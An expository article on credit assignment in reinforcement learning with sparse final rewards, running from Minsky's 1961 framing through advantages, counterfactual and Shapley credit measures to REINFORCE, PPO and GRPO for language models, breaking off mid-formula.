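# Learning from Final Results: Credit Assignment under Sparse Rewards

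## Many decisions and a single result

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. A chess program makes several dozen moves and then loses. A theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, draws thousands of inferences and either finds a proof or runs out of time. A language model writes pages of algebra, and a checker compares the last line with the known answer. In each case, the program receives feedback only on the whole attempt but has to use it to adjust individual decisions.

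Researchers also use "credit assignment" for the problem of working out which parameters inside a neural network to adjust, or which member of a team of agents earned a shared reward. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set both problems aside and reserve the word "temporal" for the case of a single agent making a sequence of decisions over time. From here on, "credit assignment" refers to this temporal case.

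### The problem in 1961

The name "credit assignment" goes back to Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Minsky took chess, checkers and the writing of computer programs as his examples. Each has a definite criterion of success, and each success or failure depends on "a vast number of internal decisions". A learning program must somehow divide the credit among them. If winning a game takes a million decisions, the program could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky said this can work in special cases, where the parts that receive the credit act more or less independently, but he added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Where decisions build on one another in hierarchies, he expected the running times to become "fantastic".

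He quoted Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of problem-solving programs, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" holds enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. A little arithmetic supports the worry. One result out of three carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits of information, whether the game lasted ten moves or two hundred. Newell's remedy was to break the task into goals and subgoals and to reinforce the subgoals whenever the program reached the goal above them. Minsky agreed, and recommended training on a graded sequence of problems as well. (Newell's doubt concerned time scales, and computers can now play vastly more games than he could count on.)

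Minsky's cautionary case was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn programming. A generator produced a random program of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. Friedberg's system ran it on a small task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits, and recorded success or failure. Each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same positions in later trials. The system did learn a few extremely simple tasks, but it took on the order of 1,000 times longer than blind chance would have. After a series of modifications it was only a little worse than chance, and its designers concluded that reinforcement by success could serve as the basis of a learning machine. Minsky disagreed, because he thought the modifications had brought the system closer to chance merely by making its search more random. He thought the trouble was that the system credited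 single instructions, even though a program works because groups of instructions act together.

### States, values and advantages

Pignatelli and colleagues lay out in full the standard vocabulary that today's literature uses for this problem. At each time step $t$ the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, the situation in which it must choose, and picks an *action* $a_t$. The environment then returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The agent's *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; in current systems it is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the first decision to the final result, and its record $(s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$ is a *trajectory*.

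The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode at step $T$:

$$G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Many authors multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Setting $\gamma = 1$ simplifies the formulas and doesn't affect anything below. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return from the start.

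The *value* of a state is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from there. The *action value* is the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows its policy. The *advantage* of that action is its action value minus the value of the state.

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

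$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage is positive when an action is better than what the policy does on average in that state, and negative when it is worse. The advantages in any state sum to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The literature has several measures of credit, and the advantage is the most convenient to start with.

### A key and a door

Consider an agent that makes three choices. It takes a key or leaves it, looks left or right, and opens a door or walks on. It picks each option with probability 1/2. At the end it receives a reward of 1 if it took the key and opened the door, and 0 otherwise. Looking left or right has no effect.

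The agent takes the key with probability 1/2 and opens the door with probability 1/2, so the value of the starting state is 1/4. Once the agent has the key, it only needs to open the door, so the value rises to 1/2. If it fails to take the key, the value falls to 0, because no later choice can make the episode succeed. The look does not change the value.

Each action's advantage is the change it makes in the expected return. Taking the key raises the expected return from 1/4 to 1/2, an advantage of 1/4. Looking left leaves it at 1/2, an advantage of 0. Opening the door with the key in hand raises it from 1/2 to a certain 1, an advantage of 1/2. The three advantages add up to 3/4, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 1/4.

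| What the agent did | Key | Look | Door | Sum of advantages | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the key, opened the door | +1/4 | 0 | +1/2 | +3/4 | 1 |
| Took the key, walked on | +1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Left the key, opened the door | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Left the key, walked on | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |

In every row, the advantages sum to the reward minus 1/4. The sum is −1/4 for all three failures, but they don't all come from the same mistake. An agent that took the key and then walked past the door has an advantage of +1/4 for the first choice and −1/2 for the second. An agent that left the key behind had already lost, so its choice at the door has an advantage of 0 whether or not it walked past. The reward is 0 in all three cases, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish them.

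Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove that the sum always comes out this way in a deterministic environment, one in which the state and the action together fix what happens next. There the action value is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, so the advantage is

$$A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

Adding these up along a trajectory, each state's value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What survives is the total reward minus the value of the first state:

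$$\sum_t A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = G_0 - V^\pi(s_0)$$

The identity holds for any trajectory, including one from another policy. It means that the advantages account for the whole result, with no part counted twice.

Chance in the environment adds a term. Suppose the door sticks on half of all tries and the reward lies in the room behind it. The starting value drops to 1/8 and the value with the key in hand to 1/4. Trying the door with the key now has an expected return of 1/2. On a successful episode, the advantages are therefore 1/8 for the key, 0 for the look and 1/4 for the door. Together with the starting value, they add up to only 1/2. The other 1/2 is luck, because the door happened to open. Pan and Schölkopf define this term as the value of the state that followed minus the average value of the states that might have followed. They obtain it by treating the environment as a second player,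 called "nature", whose moves have their own advantages. The return then splits into the starting value, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of nature's. When the door sticks, the agent's advantages are the same and the luck term is −1/2, so the agent gets the same credit for trying the door whether or not it opens.

All of this assumes that the agent can observe the full state, including whether it has the key when it is at the door. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the split to agents that observe only part of the state. The formulas have the same form, but use the history of the agent's observations and actions in place of the state.

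An action's advantage depends on the policy, so credit has to be estimated again as the policy improves. If the agent already opened the door every time, the starting value would be 1/2, taking the key would have an advantage of 1/2, and opening the door would have an advantage of 0. The successful path would have the same actions and reward as before, but taking the key would get all the credit because it would be the only step the agent sometimes got wrong.

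The calculation was easy because the odds were given. A real agent doesn't have the odds, so it must estimate the values or advantages from trajectories and their rewards.

### Sparse, delayed and outcome rewards

A *sparse reward* is zero at nearly every step, while a *delayed reward* arrives long after the action that earned it. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which Pignatelli and colleagues criticise. Someone who searches a field with a metal detector gets a sparse reward without delay, because most digs turn up nothing but the coin appears in the hole just dug. A shopkeeper who orders stock a month ahead gets delayed rewards that are not sparse, because money comes in every day but depends partly on orders placed weeks before.

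An *outcome reward* is a reward that the agent receives once, at the end of an episode, for the episode's result. It is sparse within the episode because the reward is zero at every step before the last, and it is delayed for every action except the last. This sparsity does not determine how many episodes end with a nonzero reward. In the key-and-door task, one episode in four succeeds, so the agent soon has successes and failures to compare. If a task needed twenty right choices in a row, each with a 50% chance of being right, about one episode in a million would succeed.

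Pignatelli and colleagues also define sparsity by how much the actions matter. They call an environment information-sparse to degree $\varepsilon$ if

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(G \mid s,a)\ \|\ P(G \mid s)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Even under the policy that makes actions matter most, knowing which action the agent took changes the forecast of the return by no more than $\varepsilon$ on average. They trace the condition to two causes. The environment may be so random that actions barely affect it, or the goal may occupy a small part of the possible states that only a few sequences of actions reach. More careful credit assignment can filter out some of the randomness, but it doesn't help if the agent has never reached the goal.

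### No success, no credit

An agent finds its first success through exploration, which means trying things to gain new experience. In the task with twenty necessary choices, an agent that plays a thousand episodes at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of seeing a single reward. If it sees none, every return it records is 0, and so is every value and advantage it estimates from those returns. Some of the episodes may have contained nineteen right choices, but their rewards are the same as those of every other episode. No method of credit assignment can help here, because there is no success to assign credit for.

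Minsky wrote that on hard problems, a small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its performance or a very large one. He pictured the possible programs as a landscape of mostly flat ground, or "mesas", where a learner that improves by small steps wanders without gaining any information. He thought that "finding any significant peak at all" was a more basic difficulty than getting stuck on a minor peak, which was commonly supposed to be the main danger. Friedberg's system also had this problem, since it changed one instruction at a time. Its failure therefore had two causes, and comparing its speed with chance doesn't show how much each contributed.

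Exploration and credit assignment remain hard to separate in experiments. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish them with a task much like the one above, in which the agent must pick up a key to open a door with a reward behind it. Exploration is the problem of producing the first successful trajectory, even if by luck, and credit assignment is the problem of learning from that trajectory once it is recorded. They cite several studies in which widely used algorithms learned little from a few isolated successes, and in which replaying those successes more often during training helped a great deal. Replaying adds no new experience, so at least the first gain must come from better use of what the agent already had. After that the effects mix again, since a better policy also succeeds more often and supplies more successes to learn from. They consider it a fundamental open question how high the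 success rate must be before a given method begins to converge on a good policy.

### How long episodes are now

Language models have made the problem much larger. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to solve mathematical problems, each token (a word or fragment of a word) is an action, the state is the problem plus the tokens written so far, and the model is the policy. The reward typically comes once, for the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the length of a solution as about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. The survey reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

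Tasks in which a model works as an agent, browsing websites or repairing software, run longer still. Researchers commonly treat a whole turn as one action, in which the model writes a message or a command and the environment replies. Zhang gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns per task, with totals that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults for models to repair, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. These totals may include text returned by tools, which the model read but did not choose, and so may overstate the number of decisions. Even so, Zhang's upper figure for agent tasks is around a million tokens, the same order of magnitude as the million decisions in Minsky's hypothetical example. If a failed episode contains one wrong command at turn 3 followed by dozens of sound ones, a training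 method that penalizes every step equally will punish each sound command as much as the wrong one.

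## What it means for a step to deserve credit

In the key-and-door task, taking the key has an advantage of 1/4, while other measures of credit give the same action in the same episode 1/2 or 1. These measures use different alternatives to taking the key and different assumptions about what the agent does next, so a credit value means little unless the reader knows both.

Pignatelli and colleagues fit the measures in use into one general form, the *assignment function*. It takes a context $c$, an action $a$ and a goal $g$, and returns the action's influence $y$:

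$$K: \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{G} \to \mathcal{Y}, \qquad y = K(c, a, g)$$

The context must describe the present, usually through the current state. It can also include the past, the policy that the agent will follow, or a complete recorded trajectory, which allows the action to be evaluated in hindsight. The influence is usually a single number but can be a whole distribution of returns. The advantage uses the state as its context. It also depends on the policy, but the policy isn't an explicit input, so a network that has learned advantages under one policy will keep outputting the same values after the policy changes, until someone retrains it.

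Credit also depends on the goal. If the agent only had to be holding the key at the end, taking it would have an advantage of 1/2 and opening the door an advantage of 0. Pignatelli and colleagues criticize many algorithms for representing goals loosely, for example by taking a state as the goal without specifying whether the agent has to finish there or only pass through.

Once a designer has chosen $K$, credit assignment means estimating it from recorded experience by training a model whose output matches $K$ for every context, action and goal. The definition doesn't determine which $K$ to choose. Pignatelli and colleagues compare ten common measures and regard the choice among them as an open question.

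### Optimal behaviour leaves credit open

An action can be part of an optimal policy without contributing to the result. Pignatelli and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. Any policy that gets the first choice right is optimal, even though its later actions make no difference. They argue that credit should also express how necessary an action was.

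The look in the key-and-door task has the same role. Suppose an agent always takes the key, looks left and opens the door. Its policy is perfect, but you can't tell from its behaviour or the advantages of its actions that looking left is useless. The value is 1 throughout, so all three actions have an advantage of 0. To tell which actions matter, you also need the advantages of actions the agent never takes. Leaving the key has an advantage of −1, while looking right has an advantage of 0. An agent can learn to act perfectly by repeating one successful trajectory, but it needs to know about the alternatives to assign credit. Pignatelli and colleagues expect that extra knowledge to help when the task changes, because different tasks often share the same causes and effects.

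### Four figures for the same key

Consider the successful episode in which the agent took the key, looked left and opened the door.

The advantage compares taking the key with the policy's usual behaviour at that point, which here gives 1/4. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, arrive at it from the statistics of medical and other treatments, where a treatment's effect is the difference between its outcome and another treatment's. An agent often has many other actions to choose from, so they compare the action with what would normally have happened.

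A *contrast* compares the action with an alternative that the experimenter names. If the agent leaves the key, its expected return is 0, so the contrast between taking and leaving it is 1/2. Zhang writes the general case as

$$\Delta(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a) - R(a') \;\big|\; \text{same prior state},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big]$$

Here $a$ is the action taken and $q$ is the distribution that supplies the alternative $a'$. The symbol $\rho$ covers everything about the continuation: the policy, the time limit, the treatment of chance, and the verifier, which is the program or model that decides whether the result earns the reward. Setting $q$ to "leave the key" gives 1/2. If $q$ is the agent's own policy, as it is for the advantage, half of the alternatives are also to take the key. The difference in those cases is zero, so the average falls to 1/4.

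*Necessity* keeps the rest of the episode as it was. The agent did go on to open the door. If it had left the key and still tried the door, the reward would have been 0 instead of 1, so the key gets a credit of 1. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) traces this idea to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis: one event causes a later one if the later event would not have happened without it. (The paper's own measure is a contrast, with the alternative action chosen at random.)

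Assigning credit by necessity has some awkward results. Opening the door was as necessary as picking up the key, so each action gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2, when the reward was only 1. If the agent had also picked up a spare key, neither key would have been necessary, and picking up either one would get 0. Keeping the later actions fixed can also be unrealistic, since an agent without a key might never try the door.

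The *Shapley share* divides the reward without counting any of it twice. Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 for splitting the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, apply it with each action of an episode as a participant. One way to compute it is to start with a default action at every step, here leaving the key and walking past the door. Then put the agent's real actions back one at a time and note how much each raises the reward. An action's share is its average contribution over all possible orders:

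$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ actions, and $v(S)$ is the reward when the actions in $S$ are the real ones and the rest are defaults. Restoring the key action raises the reward from 0 to 1 only if the door-opening has already been restored, which is true in half of the orders in which the actions can be restored. The key and the door-opening therefore each get a share of 1/2, and the look gets 0. With a spare key, each key would get 1/6 and the door-opening 2/3.

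The contrast and the Shapley share are both 1/2, but only by coincidence. They separate if the agent opens the door nine times in ten instead of half the time:

| Measure | Question about taking the key | Agent opens the door half the time | Agent opens the door nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | How much better is it than what the agent usually does here? | 1/4 | 0.45 |
| Contrast | How much better is it than leaving the key, given how the agent usually continues? | 1/2 | 0.9 |
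| Necessity | How much reward would this episode have lost without it? | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley share | How much of this episode's reward is its share, if all the actions divide it? | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The advantage and the contrast are useful for deciding what to do next time because they account for how the agent usually behaves afterwards, while necessity and the Shapley share explain one particular success.

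The Shapley share depends heavily on the default. If the default is a fresh random choice from the agent's original policy, the average reward is already 1/4 when every step uses the default. The key and the door then get 3/8 each, so the shares add up to 3/4. Li and colleagues show the same dependence in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. They divided the credit for a perfect 13-step episode. With random movement as the default, the credit was almost even across the steps and tapered off after the door, since from there an agent moving at random is increasingly likely to reach the goal by chance. With a default agent that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the default agent would have taken them anyway. The credit went to the key, the door and the steps in the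 first room that the default agent would have got wrong.

### Informative measures and learnable ones

Pignatelli and colleagues want a measure of credit to show how the policy should improve and to be easy to learn from experience, but they see a trade-off between the two. Causal knowledge remains reliable when the data or the goal changes, but it is notoriously hard to infer from records of which events occurred together. Action values are easier to learn because they need only the statistical association between actions and returns. However, they contain little information beyond what the current task requires, and a sudden change in the environment can make them wrong.

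Even the choice between the action value and the advantage involves this trade-off. Pan and colleagues describe a chain of states in which the agent picks "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for 0 and moves on to the same next state either way, so the choice has no later effects. The action value of either action still includes all the later rewards, so it changes whenever the agent changes its behaviour further down the chain. The advantage depends only on how often the agent picks "up" in that state. Pan and colleagues also tracked both quantities while an agent learned a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, and the advantage changed less from one policy update to the next. They expect the advantage to be unstable too when each action leads into a completely different branch of the task.

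The advantage has its own drawback, which Pan and colleagues illustrate with a two-step task. The agent picks "up" or "down" for no immediate reward, arrives in a state with only one possible action, and then receives 1 or 0 depending on its first choice. Because the second state offers no alternative action, the advantage there is 0 on both paths. An agent that looked just one step ahead, at the immediate reward and the next advantage, would get 0 for either first choice and couldn't learn which was right. It could learn this from the value of the next state, which differs between the two paths.

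Shapley shares are informative, but calculating them exactly requires the reward for every combination of real and default actions, which is 8 combinations for three actions and more than a million for twenty. Li and colleagues estimate the shares from a random sample of combinations. They found that this works less well on long chains where every action has to be right, because almost any substitution causes failure, so most sampled episodes end with no reward.

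### Trying both actions from the same state

An agent can estimate a contrast by experiment. It starts from the situation just before the decision and takes the action in one run, then starts from the same restored situation and takes the alternative in another. Both runs continue to the end of the episode under the same policy, time limit and verifier. Zhang proves that the average difference between the paired returns is an unbiased estimate of the contrast for those conditions. This holds because each run is a fair sample of what follows its action, and both runs have the same starting point, so only the action can make their average returns differ.

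In the key-and-door task, the run without the key always returns 0, while the run with it returns 1 or 0 with equal probability. A single pair therefore gives a difference of 1 or 0, never the true value of 1/2. The average of 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.05. Using the same random numbers in both runs may change how noisy the estimate is, but not the quantity it estimates. (A later section covers training algorithms that rerun episodes in this way.)

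The hard part is restoring the same situation. With a language model, the easiest method is to feed the earlier text back in, but this may not reproduce the model's stored intermediate computations or the state of its random sampler. The outside world also has to be restored, including any files the model edited or websites it logged into. Zhang cites work by Matteson (2026) in which feeding text back in added noise to estimates of the credit of single tokens. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ when nothing has been deliberately changed.

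Often we can't rerun the episode and have only logs. Comparing logged episodes then requires two further assumptions. The first is *exchangeability*, which means that among episodes in the same state, the agent's choice of action carries no information about how well either action would have turned out. The second is *positivity*, which means that both actions had some chance of occurring in that state. If the agent always takes the key, for example, we can't learn from its logs what happens when it doesn't.

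### A record that fits opposite answers

Without restoration or those assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the text history is always the same, the action equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1.

Suppose an agent looks after a server and can either restart it or wait. The agent sees a status light that is on half the time. It restarts the server when the light is on and waits when the light is off. The log contains only the text of the task, the agent's choice and the reward, so it leaves out the light. Every episode in the log succeeded.

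Two different worlds could have produced this log. In world A, restarting always works and waiting works only when the light is off. In world B, waiting always works and restarting works only when the light is on. The table gives the reward that each action would earn:

| Light | What the agent did | World A, restart | World A, wait | World B, restart | World B, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Restarted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
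| Off | Waited | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent always restarted when the light was on and waited when it was off, and those choices earn 1 in both worlds. The worlds differ only in what the opposite choices would have earned. The contrast between restarting and waiting is +1/2 in world A and −1/2 in world B. A log of a million episodes would look the same in both, so no one can determine which value is right from the text, actions and rewards.

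Adding the light to the log wouldn't help in this case. The agent never waited with the light on or restarted with it off, so positivity would still fail. Someone would have to restore the server with the light on and try waiting.

The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. The risk is greatest when a model acts on information that isn't in the log, such as an image on a web page or the state of a program it is running. Zhang sorts evidence for credit into four tiers: reruns from a restored state, logs that meet the two assumptions, simulations by a learned model of the environment, and plain predictions. Zhang adds that a measure from any tier may be useful in training, as long as nobody claims more for it than its evidence supports.

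### Does credit have to be causal?

Li and colleagues argue that an action's credit should reflect its causal effect on the total reward. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticizes policy gradient methods, a standard family of training algorithms, on similar grounds, because they credit an action with whatever rewards follow it. In a successful key-and-door episode, such a method would reward looking left as much as taking the key.

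Li and colleagues support their case with a task that separates skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, its last action decides whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward regardless of the last action. An agent that acts at random earns 1/2 on average on either branch, so both choices of first action have an advantage of 0. They consider this a fault because, when the agent succeeds on the skill branch, its first action is what allowed the last action to affect the reward. Their measure gives the first action more credit in that case than on the luck branch.

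Whether that is a fault depends on what credit should measure. For an agent that will keep acting at random, the branches are equally good. Once the agent learns the right last action, the skill branch is worth 1 and the advantage of choosing it becomes positive. The advantage measures what the action is worth to the agent as it now behaves, while Li and colleagues want credit to include what the action makes possible.

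The advantage may be causal. Pignatelli and colleagues classify it as a non-causal measure, but Pan and colleagues derive it as a causal effect. Pan and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state and that no hidden factor influences both its action and the result. Under those conditions, episodes with and without the key differ systematically only in that choice and its consequences, so comparing their average returns amounts to running an experiment, but the server log does not meet those conditions.

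The main reply to the causal view is that an agent can improve its policy with good predictions alone. Over many key-and-door episodes, the average return is the same whether the agent looked left or right, but it is higher with the key than without it. An agent that shifts towards actions with higher average returns will learn to take the key without knowing why it helps, and will have no lasting reason to prefer either direction. Li and colleagues themselves argue that replacing the reward with their causal shares leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and they present faster learning as the main benefit.

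This reply is sound when the agent learns from its own trials and chooses actions using only what it observes and some randomness. If a new agent that couldn't see the light tossed a coin to decide whether to restart or wait, its average returns would soon show which world it was in. The reply fails for an agent that learns from the old log, where both actions have a perfect record.

Predictions can also take a very long time to become accurate, and Li and colleagues provide some experimental support for this. They ran the skill-and-luck task with 100 steps per episode. Without noise, several existing methods did as well as theirs or better. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the reward at each step, or nearly 30 over a whole episode, compared with a reward of 1 for the right choices. With this noise, their method succeeded more often than any other, while two widely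 used policy gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, failed. Their method reruns part of an episode with different actions and reuses the original random events wherever the rerun stays on the original path, so much of the noise cancels when it compares the two returns. This requires a simulator that can be reset, and Li and colleagues have so far tested the training method only on small artificial tasks.

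## Policy gradients from a final result alone

REINFORCE, one of the two algorithms that failed on the noisy skill-and-luck task, is the simplest way to learn from a final result. The agent plays an episode, gets a reward at the end, and makes every action it took more likely in proportion to that reward. REINFORCE doesn't identify which actions helped, and relies on averaging over many episodes.

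In *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Williams named the algorithm REINFORCE and proved that its average update follows the gradient of the expected reward. This gradient is the direction in which small changes to the policy's parameters raise the expected reward fastest. Methods built on this result are called policy gradient methods. They include GRPO, now a standard algorithm for training language models to reason.

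### Deriving the update

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The expected reward is the reward of each possible trajectory $\tau$ times the probability of that trajectory, added up:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each trajectory is, but not the reward that a given trajectory earns. The gradient is therefore

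$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

There are far too many trajectories to add up, and the sum isn't yet an average that the agent could estimate by playing. The log-derivative identity turns it into one. The derivative of $\log P$ is $\nabla P / P$, so $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, and

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

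The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, times the probability of each action, times the probability of each state that followed:

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so all the others have a derivative of zero and drop out:

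$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

REINFORCE plays one episode, computes the quantity in the brackets, and adds a small multiple of it to $\theta$.

Because of the last step of the derivation, the agent needs no model of its environment. The environment's probabilities still determine which trajectories occur, but the agent samples those by playing and doesn't need to know how often the door sticks. It doesn't need a formula for the reward either, so a checker that outputs only pass or fail is enough. Williams suggested "non-model-based" as a better description of the algorithms than "simple". The algorithms also need little storage, because the agent can keep one running total per parameter, add the corresponding component of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ at each step, and multiply the totals by the reward at the end.

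### Why a baseline does no harm

A baseline $b$ is a number subtracted from the return, so that the update uses $R - b$ in place of $R$. It may depend on the state but not on the action the agent picks there. Its average contribution in any state is then

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The middle step uses the log-derivative identity in reverse, and the last step holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1. Any baseline of this kind therefore leaves the expected update unchanged.

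A baseline can still make a large difference to learning. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between an action that earns 2 and one that earns 1. Without a baseline, taking either action makes it more likely, so an early run of bad picks can make the agent settle on the worse one. With a baseline of 1.5, taking the worse action makes it less likely, so every update makes the better action more likely. Williams discusses a similar case and reports that baselines which track recent rewards greatly sped up learning in experiments, although his theorem gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

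### The key, the look and the noise

In the key-and-door task, each of the three choices has its own logit, a number that the policy converts into the probability of taking the key, looking left or opening the door. When a logit is 0, that probability is 1/2, and the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's choice with respect to the logit is +1/2 if the agent took that option and −1/2 if it took the other.

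If the agent takes the key, looks left, opens the door and receives its reward of 1, all three logits go up by 1/2 (before scaling by the learning rate), so the look gets as much credit as the key. Their mean updates over many episodes differ. Half of all successes include a look to the right, which lowers the look's logit by 1/2, so its mean update is 0. Every success includes the key, and one episode in four succeeds, so the key's mean update is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125.

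| Baseline | Key: mean update | Key: variance | Look: mean update | Look: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1/4, the average reward | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.047 |
| Value of the current state | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |

The means are the same in every row, consistent with the proof. A badly chosen baseline adds noise. For example, a baseline of 1 would triple the look's variance to 0.1875. The value of the current state works best here because it accounts for whether the agent already has the key, but the agent has to learn state values with a critic, which the next section covers.

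If the episode also includes 1,000 irrelevant choices, each with its own logit, the key's update is unaffected and the irrelevant logits drift at random. In a neural network, however, decisions share weights. In the extreme case, a single weight raises every logit at once. If the key and the door were the only choices, the update to this weight would have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.19, and averaging three episodes would reduce the standard error to the size of the mean. With the 1,000 extra choices, the mean is still 0.25, but the variance is about 63, and the same precision takes about 1,000 episodes. Subtracting a baseline of 1/4 from the reward reduces that to about 750.

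Williams had found the episodic version of REINFORCE "especially slow" and gave the same reason, that it spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. For language models the arithmetic overstates the problem, because at most tokens one option has nearly all the probability. A choice that the policy makes one way 99% of the time contributes a variance of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an even choice. The noise in a long solution therefore depends mostly on how many uncertain choices it contains, which may be far fewer than its tokens.

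### Clipping the update

The derivation assumes that the episodes come from the current policy. After one update they come from a slightly outdated one, so strictly the agent should discard them and play new ones. That is expensive when an episode is thousands of tokens long. PPO (proximal policy optimization) allows several updates on the same episodes by limiting how much each can gain. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives PPO's objective for each token in terms of the ratio $w_t$ between the token's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one:

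$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

$A_t$ is an estimate of the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10. The objective stops rising once the probability reaches 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or 0.08 if it is negative. Past that limit, the token's own term has zero gradient, but updates for other tokens can still move its probability further.

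PPO divides credit among the steps through its advantage estimate, not through clipping. The estimate normally needs a critic, which for language models is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* adds that a critic that must be accurate at every token is hard to train when only the last token gets a reward.

### Leave-one-out baselines and GRPO

A language model can answer the same question many times, so its other answers can supply the baseline. Sample $m$ answers with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_m$, and compare each with the average of the rest:

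$$R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{m}{m-1}\,\big(R_i - \bar R\big)$$

$\bar R$ is the average reward over all $m$ answers. The other answers don't depend on the tokens in answer $i$, so their average reward is a valid baseline. This method is called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). The right-hand side shows that subtracting the average of the whole group, including answer $i$, gives the same update up to a constant factor. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out this equivalence in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

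GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's average and also divides by its standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_m)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets this same advantage. GRPO then maximizes PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each answer and over the answers in the group:

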